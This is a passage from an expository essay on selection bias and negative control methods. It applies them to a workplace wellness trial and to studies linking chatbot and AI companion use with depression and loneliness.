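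In the ordinary comparison, iThrive appeared to save more than $1,600 a year in medical spending per participant, get people running and keep them in their jobs, but the randomised comparison supports none of these effects. David Molitor told The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, that if the team had published only the ordinary comparison, its headline could have been that wellness programmes cut spending, improve exercise and reduce departures, even after controlling for many confounders.

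Adjustment removed more than half of the gap in race participation and over a third of the gap in gym visits, but the remaining gaps were still several standard errors from zero. Adjustment did not make the two groups comparable, even though the procedure could adjust for employees' past races and gym visits.

The evidence on spending is weaker than it first appears. Jones and colleagues point out that the adjusted estimate of −$104 lies outside the 99% confidence interval of the randomised one, but it does so only by about $3, and the −$104 is itself uncertain. If the two estimates were independent, they would differ by about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The same rough calculation gives 2.8 for the races, which makes them the clearest case of selection bias in the table.

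Participants already spent $115 a month less than non-participants before the programme, which accounts for most of the $137 gap afterwards. The remaining $22 is well within the margin of error of the trial's estimate. The same subtraction works less well for gym visits. The gap was 2.2 visits before the programme and 3.5 after it, leaving an apparent gain of 1.3 visits that the unadjusted randomised estimate does not show. This may be chance, since both gaps are imprecise. But people may also join a health programme in a year when they already mean to exercise more, and that intention would not show up in last year's gym records.

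This check can't be done for leaving the job, because everyone still worked at the university when the study began. Someone who plans to resign in the spring has little reason to book a health screening in September, and that alone could produce much of the 8-point gap.

The trial did find effects on the outcomes in the last two rows of the table. Screening was part of iThrive, and both methods showed that participants were about six percentage points more likely to have been screened, so screening works as a positive control. For employees' opinion of management, the ordinary comparison did not show an effect that the trial found. Employees who declined the invitation still knew that their employer was offering a health programme. This probably improved their opinion too, which would explain why the comparison showed no difference between them and participants. If so, dividing by 56% exaggerates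 the effect per participant, but the estimated effect of the invitation is still sound.

### What the trial did to earlier findings

Jones and colleagues collected 112 estimates from earlier studies of how wellness programmes affect medical spending and absence from work. The 95% confidence intervals from their trial exclude 43 of the 55 spending estimates and 51 of the 57 absence estimates, or 94 (84%) in total. The spending count falls to 40 if extremely large medical bills are not capped.

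A widely cited 2010 review by Baicker, Cutler and Song reported that each dollar spent on wellness programmes saved $3.27 in medical costs and $2.73 in absence costs. The upper limits of the trial's 99% intervals for these savings are lower, at $2.61 and $0.60.

Selection cannot explain all of this disagreement, because 22 of the earlier estimates came from randomised trials and the Illinois results rule out 21 of those as well. Other programmes may have worked better, but publication bias is also likely. From the 40 earlier estimates with standard errors, Jones and colleagues calculated that statistically insignificant results were about a third as likely to be published as results showing significant savings. The contrast within the trial is therefore better evidence of selection bias, since both of its estimates cover the same programme, employees and year.

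### Longer follow-up and a second trial

The results changed little over time. After 30 months, with extreme bills capped, the invited group's medical spending was $5.70 a month higher than the control group's (interval −$33.80 to $45.10). About 20% of the employees had left their jobs by then, at nearly the same rate in both groups.

*Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health* (Reif, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports clinical measurements from the same trial after one and two years. It found no significant effect on weight, blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar, diagnoses, or visits to doctors and hospitals. But invited employees were more likely to say they had a primary care doctor (92% against 86%), and they rated their own risk of problems such as high cholesterol slightly lower. Only 1,761 of the 4,834 employees came to the two-year screening, although attendees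 from the two groups had similar characteristics at the start of the trial.

Song and Baicker (2019), in *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes*, reported a separate trial at BJ's Wholesale Club, an American retail chain. They randomised whole worksites instead of individuals, which allows for colleagues influencing one another. Twenty sites with 4,037 employees received a programme on nutrition, exercise and stress, and 140 sites with 28,937 employees did not. After 18 months, employees at the programme sites were more likely to report regular exercise (70% against 62%) and active weight management (69% against 55%). The programme had no significant effect on the other 78 outcomes, which included body mass index, medical spending and absence. The three-year results were similar, according to SHRM's *Study Stokes Fresh Scrutiny of Wellness Programs'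 Value* (2021).

In both trials, almost all the changes were in what employees reported about themselves. They may have made real changes that were too small to affect their weight or blood pressure, or they may have learned which answers sound healthy. A survey about a chatbot that promises to improve mood could have the same problem, and randomisation does not remove it.

### Objections

Supporters of wellness programmes criticised the first-year results. In the Global Wellness Institute's *Expert response: recent negative study on workplace wellness is inherently flawed* (2018), the researcher Kenneth Pelletier argued that the study had lasted less than a year, had ignored components such as support from company leaders, and contradicted many earlier studies. The longer follow-up addresses the objection about time, at least up to 30 months. The appeal to earlier studies is weak because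 many of them compared volunteers with non-volunteers, which is the method in dispute.

Another critic, Goetzel, objected that a different programme might do more and that other statistical methods suit wellness programmes better than randomised trials. *The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study* replied that the investigators had designed iThrive to resemble typical programmes. An editorial published with the Song and Baicker trial, quoted in WJCT's *How Well Do Workplace Wellness Programs Work?*, suggested that such broad programmes may be too short and too light to have much effect, and recommended targeting higher-risk employees.

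Low take-up is a more serious limit. J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs on health* (2019), a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, puts participation at 56% in Illinois and 35% at BJ's, and suggests that the employees with most to gain may have stayed away. Dividing the effect of being invited by the share who joined corrects for dilution, but the result applies only to people who join when invited, so it can't show what iThrive would have done for the heavy smokers who declined.

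These objections all concern whether a better or longer programme, or one with different participants, would improve health. None explains why two methods produced different results for the same programme. Contact between the groups could have hidden a real effect by helping the control group too, but only 3% of that group said they had ever discussed iThrive with a colleague, compared with 44% of the treatment group.

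### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Chatbots resemble iThrive in the ways that produced the bias. Many are free, most people can choose whether to use them, and only some do. The worker surveys described earlier found that education and motivation predict who adopts generative AI, much as past exercise predicted who joined iThrive. The Illinois results therefore give good reason to doubt that adjusting for age, education, income and last year's mood makes a chatbot survey trustworthy.

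But the size and direction of this bias can't be assumed to hold for chatbot studies. Chatbots also attract lonely and distressed people, whereas iThrive mostly attracted people with lower medical costs and healthier habits. iThrive also had very little effect, so selection explained almost the whole gap between participants and non-participants. A chatbot may well have real effects, good or bad, and a gap found in a survey would then combine those effects with selection. Experiments that assign people to use or give up chatbots can separate them directly.

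iThrive opened in August 2016, so it could not have affected any earlier records. But people start using chatbots at different times and often gradually, so the period before adoption is harder to identify, and most surveys did not follow them during that period.

An employer could still copy the Illinois design by offering chatbot licences to randomly chosen staff, then comparing users with non-users among those who received the offer. But many employees already use free chatbots, so the offer might raise use only a little. In Illinois the invitation raised participation from zero to 56%, and dividing by that increase raised the standard error for gym visits from 0.73 per invited employee to 1.31 per participant. If a licence offer raised chatbot use by only 10 percentage points, the division would multiply the standard error by ten, and the trial would need about 30 times as many employees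 to match the precision of the Illinois estimate.

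## Surveys of generative AI use and depression in the United States

The Illinois researchers could measure selection because they had both a trial and a non-randomized comparison of the same employees. A team led by the psychiatrist Roy Perlis of Massachusetts General Hospital has used survey data to make a rougher version of that contrast for generative AI and depression. In its first study, from January 2026, people who used AI daily reported more depressive symptoms than people who never used it. In its second, from May, frequent users fared no worse than other people over the following months.

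### The January study

Perlis and colleagues used one round of a recurring internet survey, which 20,847 adults answered between 20 April and 27 May 2025. Respondents came from commercial panels, with quotas in each state for age, gender and ethnicity, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the US population. Respondents used a seven-step scale to report how often they used AI. Just over half (54.4%) never used it, and 10.3% used it at least once a day.

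Respondents also filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire that covers nine symptoms. People rate how often they had each symptom in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Doctors typically refer people for treatment at a score of 10 or more.

People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher for depressive symptoms than people who never used it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.62), after adjustment for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and whether they lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. People who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than people who never used it (0.35 to 1.37). The intervals overlap heavily, so the two groups of users may not differ, and there is no sign that using AI more often within a day goes with more symptoms.

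The standard deviation of the scores was 6.7 points, so a gap of 1.08 is about 0.16 SD. Daily users also had 29% higher odds of scoring 10 or more. Among people who used AI less than daily or never, 25.9% scored that high, and 29% higher odds would raise the figure to about 31%. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study*, a set of comments collected for journalists, the psychologist Chris Ferguson dismissed correlations of this size as too trivial to worry about. A small gap could still matter across millions of users, but a modest amount of selection could also produce it even if AI use had no effect on depression.

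Daily users also reported more anxiety and irritability, with raw gaps of about 0.1 and 0.15 SD. A general trait that affects how people feel or how they report their feelings would produce this pattern. But AI use could plausibly affect all three moods, so neither anxiety nor irritability can serve as a negative control outcome for depression.

### Who used AI every day

The table compares the 2,152 daily users with the 18,695 other respondents, most of whom never used AI.

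| Characteristic | Daily users (%) | Everyone else (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 61.5 | 48.5 |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 53.9 | 37.4 |
| Aged 65 or over | 7.2 | 21.6 |
| College or graduate degree | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 34.2 | 18.3 |
| Living in an urban area | 40.8 | 27.8 |
| PHQ-9 score of 10 or more | 32.0 | 25.9 |

The income and education differences persisted when the researchers considered all the background traits together. The odds of daily use were about three times as high for people with a graduate degree as for people who had not finished high school, and nearly twice as high in the top income band as in the bottom one. Higher income and more education usually go with better mental health. Daily users were still more likely to report at least moderate depressive symptoms, so if selection explains the gap, some less visible trait must have outweighed these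 advantages.

The survey did not record psychiatric diagnoses that predated AI use, which Perlis and colleagues name as a possible confounder. They also say their results are equally consistent with depression leading to AI use and with AI use leading to depression. David Ellis, a behavioural scientist at the University of Bath, told the Science Media Centre that social isolation might be another unmeasured cause.

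This profile describes the spring of 2025, and use has spread since. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026. *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reported that 24% used them every day, with rates of 34% among people in their thirties and forties and 7% among those aged 65 or over. Part of the rise from 10.3% to 24% may come from the different sample and wording. Even so, early and later adopters probably differ from non-users in different ways, so an estimate of selection from 2025 may not hold for 2026.

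Non-users are also self-selected. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots. Loss of interest is a symptom of depression, so depression may keep some people from trying AI while leading others to seek comfort from it.

### Differences by purpose and age

Respondents to the January survey could report using AI for personal reasons, work or school, and could choose more than one. Among daily users, 87.1% reported personal use, 48.0% work and 11.4% school. When Perlis and colleagues added all three purposes to their model, only personal use had a statistically significant association with depressive symptoms, at 0.31 points (interval 0.10 to 0.52).

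Distressed people turning to chatbots for comfort would produce this result, because they would count as personal users. A harmful effect of personal conversations would produce it too. Employment also complicates the comparison with work use. People who use AI at work have jobs, and people with jobs tend to be less depressed than people without them, but the researchers did not adjust for employment. Work use could therefore be associated with slightly worse mood among employed people and still show no association overall.

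The three categories are also broad. David Harley of the British Psychological Society told the Science Media Centre that they do not separate asking for emotional advice from looking up a fact or improving a piece of writing. Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Frequency*, used finer categories in a survey of 3,283 university students, most of them in Guangxi, China. Students reported how often they used AI and for which of eight purposes, and completed a ten-question depression scale. The researchers adjusted for family background, year of study and institution.

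How often students used AI had no detectable relation to their depressive symptoms, though most used it so often that there was little variation to study. Symptoms did vary with what students used AI for. Students who searched for information with it had about 0.26 SD fewer symptoms than those who did not, and those who translated with it had about 0.12 SD fewer. Students who used it for writing, programming or companionship had between 0.10 and 0.15 SD more. These gaps are converted from the published coefficients.

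Students who used AI for help with code had more depressive symptoms, and those who used it for translation had fewer. These associations more likely reflect differences in students' subject, workload and confidence than effects of AI. Programming students may be under more pressure, and the 13% who never use AI to look things up are an unusual group at universities where most students use it constantly. The strongest association in the study has a similar weakness. Students who agreed with the statement "When I cannot use AI, I feel anxious" had more depressive symptoms, but an anxious person is likely to agree with many statements about feeling anxious.

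In the American data, the gap in symptoms also varied with age. It was 1.22 points among people aged 25 to 44 and 1.38 points among those aged 45 to 64, and it was not statistically significant among younger or older adults. Perlis and colleagues write in their summary that the link between daily use and depression held "particularly among younger users", but it was strongest among those aged 45 to 64. The youngest group contained only 214 daily users and the oldest only 155, so the estimates for those groups have margins of error of at least a point either way. In formal tests, the association varied significantly with age, but there was no significant difference between men and women.

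### Why the social media check is not a negative control

Perlis and colleagues suspected that AI use might simply mark people who spend a lot of time online, so they tested whether social media use could explain the association between AI use and depression. How often people used AI had a correlation of 0.00 with both how often they used social media and how often they posted. Adding both social media measures to the model did not change the association between AI use and depression. They concluded that the association does not simply reflect online behaviour.

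The second step adds little to the first. AI users and non-users hardly differed in their social media use, so adjusting for it could not change the estimate much, whatever its effect on mood. The check therefore rules out social media use as a confounder, but it gives no information about confounders unrelated to social media use, which could include past depression, a recent bereavement or loneliness at home.

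The main text of the January study contains no negative control outcome. Such an outcome would replace the PHQ-9 score in the model, whereas the study included social media use as a possible explanation for depression.

Social media use is not a clean negative control outcome, despite its zero correlation with AI use, because people who spend an hour with a chatbot may spend less time scrolling. The relative influence of income, education and distress may also be quite different for social media use than for depression. Social media use would not work as a negative control exposure either, because it may affect mood.

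The zero correlation between AI use and social media use does make it less likely that careless respondents who tick high numbers on every question produced the link between AI use and depression. Such respondents would probably have produced a link between AI use and social media use too.

The check is less useful against Ferguson's objection, made to the Science Media Centre, that depressed people overestimate their use of technology. Unlike random mistakes about AI use, which would shrink the gap, overestimates by depressed people could create one. They would also inflate the same people's reports of social media use, but only slightly. The correlation between daily AI use and PHQ-9 scores was only about 0.05, so even if overestimation explained all of it, the correlation between the two kinds of use would probably rise by 0.01 or less, which is too little for the check to detect.

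### Selection in two directions

Daily users were richer and better educated than other people, and several surveys suggest that some were also more distressed. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a survey in which almost half of the generative AI users with severe psychological distress turned to it for help, compared with nearly a third of adult users overall. In a study of nearly 100,000 young adults, those who asked AI health questions had 46% greater odds of screening positive for depression (University of Florida, *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression*, 2026).

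Neither result establishes that the distress came first. The first concerns people who already used AI, so it shows that distressed users want different things from it, not that distress led them to start. People might naturally feel unwell and then ask about their symptoms, but the researchers in the Florida study caution that their data do not show cause and effect. The best evidence on timing is still Folk and Dunn's year-long survey, in which isolated people went on to use chatbots more for social purposes.

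If both kinds of selection operate, a negative control outcome that responds to only one of them can mislead. Suppose chatbots have no effect on mood, but users exceed non-users by 0.5 SD on each of two hidden traits. The first is prosperity, meaning money, education and the security they bring, and each SD of it lowers depressive symptoms by 0.3 SD. The second is distress from before they took up the chatbot, and each SD of it raises symptoms by 0.3 SD. Relative to non-users, prosperity lowers users' symptoms by 0.15 SD and earlier distress raises them by 0.15 SD, so the two biases cancel and the survey correctly shows no gap in symptoms.

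As a negative control, the researchers choose the number of foreign holidays people took in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Each additional SD of prosperity raises this number by 0.4 SD, and earlier distress has no effect on it. Users are 0.5 SD more prosperous than non-users, so they took 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 SD more holidays. This difference suggests bias, so cautious researchers would discount the estimate even though it happens to be right.

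Adjusting for income and education makes the problem worse. The table is based on the assumptions that the adjustment removes all the influence of prosperity and that the two traits are unrelated.

| Comparison | Bias from prosperity (SD) | Bias from earlier distress (SD) | Gap in symptoms (SD) | Gap in control (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0 | 0.20 |
| After adjusting for prosperity | 0 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |

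After adjustment, the control shows no gap and the harmless chatbot appears to increase depressive symptoms by 0.15 SD. That is almost exactly the size of the gap in the January study, which adjusted for income and education but not for past mental health. The match doesn't prove that the January gap arose this way, but it does show that adjusting for the recorded advantages of AI users can uncover a hidden disadvantage, much as adjusting for recorded illness made influenza vaccines look more protective in Seattle.

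A better control in the example would be each person's PHQ-9 score from before they used a chatbot. Prosperity and distress would affect the earlier score in the same proportions as the later one, so the gap in earlier scores would equal the bias both before adjustment (0) and after it (0.15 SD). Researchers could not use the gap in a control that responds only to prosperity to correct the published 1.08 points.

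### The emulated trial

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, followed the same people over time. They used target trial emulation, which means analysing survey data by the rules of a hypothetical randomised trial that researchers would ideally run. Researchers using this method specify who could enter the trial, which groups to compare, when follow-up starts and what to measure at the end. They then usually weight participants so that the groups are similar on the recorded traits.

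The data came from three rounds of a national internet survey between 18 June 2024 and 8 January 2025. Of the 19,099 adults who took part at the start, 2,862 (15.0%) were high-frequency users, defined as using AI multiple times a week or more. Only 3,109 (16.3%) returned for follow-up. Among them, frequent use made no significant difference to the change in PHQ-9 scores, with an estimate of −0.18 points (interval −0.94 to 0.59), slightly in the frequent users' favour.

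The upper end of that interval is just over half of the 1.08-point gap in the January study. The two estimates differ by about 2.6 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In comments quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, the team wrote that "prior cross-sectional findings may have arisen from confounding". This is plausible, because comparing changes in people's scores removes any stable difference in mood between users and non-users.

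However, the two studies compared different groups. The January estimate compares daily users with people who never used AI, while the later one compares frequent users with everyone else, including occasional users. In the January data, 46% of the people who used AI at least multiple times a week did not use it daily. If heavier use were harmful, including these lighter users in the frequent group and occasional users in the comparison group would shrink the estimate.

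Many of the frequent users had presumably been using AI for months before the first survey. If it had harmed their mood in the first few weeks, their starting scores would already include that harm, and a study of later changes would miss it. A randomised trial avoids this problem because treatment begins at the start of follow-up.

### Dropout and dates

Five in six people did not answer the follow-up, so the result depends on who did. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, only about 470 of them did, so the sample could miss a small gap on a control outcome. Researchers can use weights to correct for dropout that depends on recorded traits, such as a high depression score at the start, but not for dropout that depends on later changes in people who never answered again.

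Depressed people often drop out of remote studies sooner than others, which could hide some harm. Suppose AI raised the depression scores of one frequent user in ten by 5 points, an average effect of 0.5 points. If 16% of the unaffected users returned but only 8% of the affected ones did, the average effect among those who returned would be about 0.26 points.

Perlis and colleagues also used a machine-learning method called generalised causal forests to look for groups in whom the effect of AI use was larger or smaller, and found no significant variation (p = 0.81). In a sample of 3,109 with few frequent users, this method could easily miss a small group that AI harms. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out harm to vulnerable people, but they still conclude that AI is unlikely to increase depressive symptoms in most US adults, which is rather confident for a study that lost 84%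 of its participants.

The May paper, an emulated trial, uses older data than the January paper, although it was published later. Its last survey round ended more than three months before the January paper's survey began. It followed people for less than seven months, in a period when fewer of them used AI often. At the start of the trial, 15% of respondents used AI at least multiple times a week, compared with 19% in the January paper's survey in the spring of 2025. The trial therefore did not retest the people who had shown the 1.08-point gap, and neither study covers the chatbots of late 2026 or the much larger group of people who used them daily by then.

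A negative control outcome would have made the null result easier to interpret, because hidden advantages among frequent users could cancel out a real harm. In the abstract, Perlis and colleagues mention no negative control outcome, but they do report several sensitivity analyses with "alternate outcome definitions", none of which showed a significant effect. Redefining the outcome, for instance by counting people above a cut-off score, tests whether the result depends on how researchers measure depression. AI could affect depression under any definition, so these analyses cannot show whether frequent users and other people were comparable.

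The team may already hold data for a better check. The survey behind the January study began as the COVID States Project, and Perlis and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on depression from their earlier surveys, published a year before ChatGPT came out. For anyone who gave a PHQ-9 score then and answered again in 2025, ChatGPT could not have influenced the earlier score. If people who later became daily users already scored about a point higher in 2021, selection would explain most of the January gap. The obstacle is again that few people came back, probably even fewer over four years than over seven months.

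## Users of AI companions: comparison groups and people who were already lonely

AI companions are chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Many users want company, so earlier loneliness is a more obvious source of bias in studies of them than in surveys of general AI use. One study of Reddit posts attempts to address this bias by comparing users of Replika, a companion app, with three other groups. It has no negative control outcome, but two of its comparison groups resemble negative control exposures.

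### How the Reddit study found and matched its users

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, collected 47,923 posts that 10,643 people made on Reddit's main Replika forum between January 2023 and February 2025. To separate users from onlookers, they searched for common phrases that showed someone was using the app, all of which contained "my Replika" or "my Rep". They found 3,451 people who had written one. They set each person's start date as their first post or comment in any of seven Replika forums, then gathered everything they wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

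The researchers built the comparison groups in a similar way. One contained 13,383 people from forums about ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and another contained 13,016 from forums about the voice assistants Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant. The third contained 10,055 people from forums about films and cute animals who had not posted about AI assistants. These people had no start date, so the researchers gave each one a placebo date, with the dates spread over time like the Replika users' start dates.

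The team measured distress as the share of a person's posts flagged by a classifier, a program trained to recognise the language people use in forums such as r/depression. They used existing classifiers for depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts, and trained a similar one for loneliness. Each classifier was right about 90% of the time on test posts, but a loneliness classifier with that accuracy can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags if lonely posts are rare.

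Yuan and colleagues then estimated each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with their posting habits, vocabulary and earlier level of distressed language belonged to the Replika group. They compared people with similar scores and dropped those without good matches. This left 1,984 Replika users, 57% of the original group, and the users they dropped may include some of the loneliest. The largest difference between the groups on any recorded trait fell from 0.42 SD to 0.23 SD. That is within the team's limit of 0.25, but it is large enough to matter when the estimated effects are small.

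Finally, they used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. If Replika users had always written more lonely posts than the comparison group by a constant amount, the subtraction would remove that difference.

### What the estimates show

The table gives the results in percentage points of a person's posts. All are statistically significant except the anxiety result in the comparison with voice assistant users.

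| Language in posts | Replika vs general chatbots | Replika vs voice assistants | Replika vs no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Stress | 0.65 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The increase in lonely language amounts to about one extra post in every 170 to 230. Because such posts were rare to begin with, the relative increase is much larger. In a simpler comparison of matched groups, lonely language was 63% to 106% more common among Replika users.

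Posts in the Replika forums may explain part of the increase. By definition, they all fall on or after the start date, and people go there to write about love, loss and loneliness. Unless the researchers removed these posts, the share of lonely-sounding language would rise even if nobody's feelings had changed. Removing posts in AI forums from every group would show how much of the increase they explain.

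The study counts someone as a Replika user only if they wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep", which a person who tried the app for a week and forgot about it is unlikely to do. It required no such sign of attachment from the comparison groups.

Other results depended on the comparison group. Replika users' posting frequency fell relative to general chatbot users and people with no AI activity, but rose relative to voice assistant users. Readability, which Yuan and colleagues treat as a possible sign of cognitive improvement, rose by an implausible 149% relative to voice assistant users and did not change significantly relative to the other two groups. Replika users went through only one set of changes, so these differences must come mainly from the comparison groups.

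### Voice assistants and general chatbots as negative control exposures

Subtracting one published estimate from another shows how much the comparison groups differed. Lonely language among Replika users rose by 0.44 points relative to people with no AI activity and by 0.58 relative to voice assistant users. Voice assistant users therefore changed by about 0.44 − 0.58 = −0.14 points relative to people with no AI activity. The table repeats this calculation for the other outcomes. The calculated differences have no standard errors, and they are approximate because the published estimates come from separate regressions.

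| Language in posts | Voice assistants vs no AI | General chatbots vs no AI | Replika vs no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Depression | −0.16 | 0.39 | 1.67 |
| Anxiety | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.54 |
| Stress | 0.77 | 1.47 | 2.12 |
| Suicidal thoughts | −0.34 | −0.78 | 0.61 |

Joining a forum about Alexa should have almost no effect on stress, yet the method estimates an effect of 0.77 points, more than a third of the Replika estimate. For suicidal thoughts, the false effect is more than half the size of the Replika estimate and in the opposite direction. The Replika estimate for depression is much more credible because it is about ten times the size of the voice assistant estimate.

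A negative control exposure must also attract similar people. Comparing Replika users with voice assistant users accounts for traits the two groups share, such as an interest in gadgets and a habit of discussing them online. It does little to account for loneliness, the trait that matters most, because people rarely buy a smart speaker for company. So although voice assistants meet the requirement of having no effect fairly well, the depression estimate could pass this check and still come entirely from earlier distress.

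People from the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude forums are a closer match for Replika users, so comparing the two groups should remove more of the difference due to curiosity about AI. But general chatbots may affect wellbeing too. *Digital Companionship*, a survey of Replika and ChatGPT users (2025), describes the uses of companions and assistants as overlapping. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, warn that general-purpose chatbots can become companions through repeated conversation. If Replika and ChatGPT both raised lonely language by 0.3 points, comparing their users would show no effect. If ChatGPT lowered it by 0.3 points and Replika did nothing, Replika would look harmful.

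The comparison with general chatbots therefore estimates the difference between two products, which is useful to someone choosing between them but can't show whether either is better than using no chatbot. Stress could have risen by 1.47 points among general chatbot users because of the chatbots, or because stressed people, perhaps with deadlines, started using them.

People with no AI activity are the clearest baseline for using no chatbot, and their placebo dates help remove changes that affected all of Reddit, such as a frightening news event. But this comparison doesn't remove any of the differences between people who join AI forums and people who don't, including loneliness. None of the three groups removes the effect of a rise in loneliness that led someone to try Replika.

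### Loneliness that begins shortly before adoption

Difference-in-differences removes constant differences between groups, but not a change in one group around the start date. Suppose Replika has no effect, but a quarter of its users lose a partner or close friends one month before their first forum post. Their share of lonely posts jumps from 0.5% to 2.5% and stays there. Their average is (11 × 0.5 + 2.5) / 12, or about 0.67%, in the year before the first post and 2.5% in the year after, an increase of 1.83 points. Averaged over all Replika users, the increase is 0.46 points, almost the same as the estimate in the study.

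The example is invented, but Yuan and colleagues' interviews with 18 companion users make it believable. One man whose girlfriend had died chose a celebrity character that reminded him of her. Others started during periods of loneliness or remote work. The researchers accept that they can't rule out life events as an explanation. They checked whether the groups followed similar trends in the year before the start date, but only by looking at smoothed curves, which could easily blur a rise in the last few weeks.

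The start date is also a problem, because a person may have used Replika, which launched in 2017, for months before posting about it. The "before" year could then already include some of Replika's effects, good or bad, and the analysis would understate them.

### Who takes up companions

The best evidence that loneliness comes before social chatbot use is still Folk and Dunn's year-long survey, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Of its 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four rounds, according to Hedrih. In each round, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, for example to get advice on a life decision or have regular conversations. Major life events, including breakups and house moves, did not predict greater use. This counts against sudden events being the main reason people turn to chatbots, although the events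 Hedrih lists do not include bereavement.

Chatbot use predicted later loneliness only on the survey's single-question measure, not on the broader one. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, that a chatbot would have a harder time shifting a person's stable self-image. Measurement error could also explain the difference. A single question measures loneliness imprecisely, so adjusting for the answer doesn't fully account for earlier loneliness. The remaining loneliness could lead people to use chatbots and also make them lonelier at the next survey. With a more reliable measure, less would remain, and the association between chatbot use and later loneliness would weaken or disappear.

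*The Rise of AI Companions*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, covers 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Among the 237 people who donated their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. A survey that asks only about people's main reason for using chatbots would therefore put many who use them for company in the comparison group.

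People whose main purpose was companionship scored 0.48 points lower on a seven-point wellbeing scale than other users (95% interval 0.25 to 0.70). The gap was 0.22 points in a model that included the size of people's social networks but left out how intensively they used the chatbot. Leaving out intensity, rather than including network size, probably accounts for much of the change, because the gap was also smaller (0.28 points) in another model that left out intensity and included how much people confided in the chatbot.

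Companionship users had social networks about 0.3 SD smaller than other users, and each additional SD of network size was associated with 0.49 points more wellbeing. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, smaller networks would explain about 0.14 points of the 0.48-point gap in wellbeing. The rest could be an effect of companionship or of traits that network size measures poorly, such as feeling lonely among friends. Some of the 0.14 points could also be an effect of the chatbot, if it led people to see less of their friends.

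The researchers name reverse causation as a possible explanation in the paper. Stanford HAI's article about the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), is less cautious. It quotes one of the researchers as saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", a claim that a survey taken at one time can't support.

Zhang and colleagues followed a largely similar group of 1,182 Character.AI users for a year on average. After they accounted for wellbeing at the start and chatbot use at the end, earlier use had no significant direct link to later wellbeing. The remaining links ran through use at the end, which they measured at the same time as later wellbeing, so low wellbeing could have caused the use. Only 439 people returned for the follow-up. People with lower wellbeing at the start were more likely to return,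 and heavy users were less likely.

Two surveys found more psychological distress among people who use AI for support or companionship. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49. About 35% used AI for mental health support at least once in a typical week. People with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 71% higher odds of doing so (interval 36% to 115%), after adjustment for income, education and other traits. People who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.4 times the odds of heavy use. *Scientists observe "striking" link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 2023 survey of more than 5,600 adults in six European countries. Users of social chatbots were more distressed than non-users in all six countries, and lonelier in four.

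These one-off surveys can't show that distress came first, and the link between companion use and loneliness differs between populations. Among older people in Guangzhou, China, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports less loneliness among those who used AI for company. Chatbots may have helped them, or the older people who took up a new technology may already have been better connected. In most studies of companions, distressed people are probably more likely to become users, but researchers should check for this in each population.

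### A control outcome that responds to earlier loneliness

The most useful negative control outcome for a companion study is loneliness from before the person started using a companion. Yuan and colleagues could have run a version of this check with the data they had, by moving every start date back a year and repeating their analysis on the two years before people joined a Replika forum. A rise in lonely language among future Replika users would suggest selection, unless they had started using the app long before they posted about it.

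This check would detect a slow decline but could miss a recent shock. In the bereavement example, the average share of lonely posts would rise by only 0.04 points between the two earlier years, because eleven of the twelve months in the later year were normal. The researchers would also need to compare the groups month by month just before the start date.

Surveys without earlier loneliness scores could ask whether people saw a counsellor before they first used a chatbot. Later chatbot use can't change that, and people who were distressed then are more likely to have sought help. But counselling also depends on money and access, so a difference between groups could reflect prosperity rather than earlier distress. The question must specify dates because chatbot use may affect current counselling, which makes it unsuitable as a control. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, 28% of people who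 had used both AI and a counsellor said they had seen professionals less often since they started using AI. The number of close friends has the same weakness, because companions may displace time with other people.

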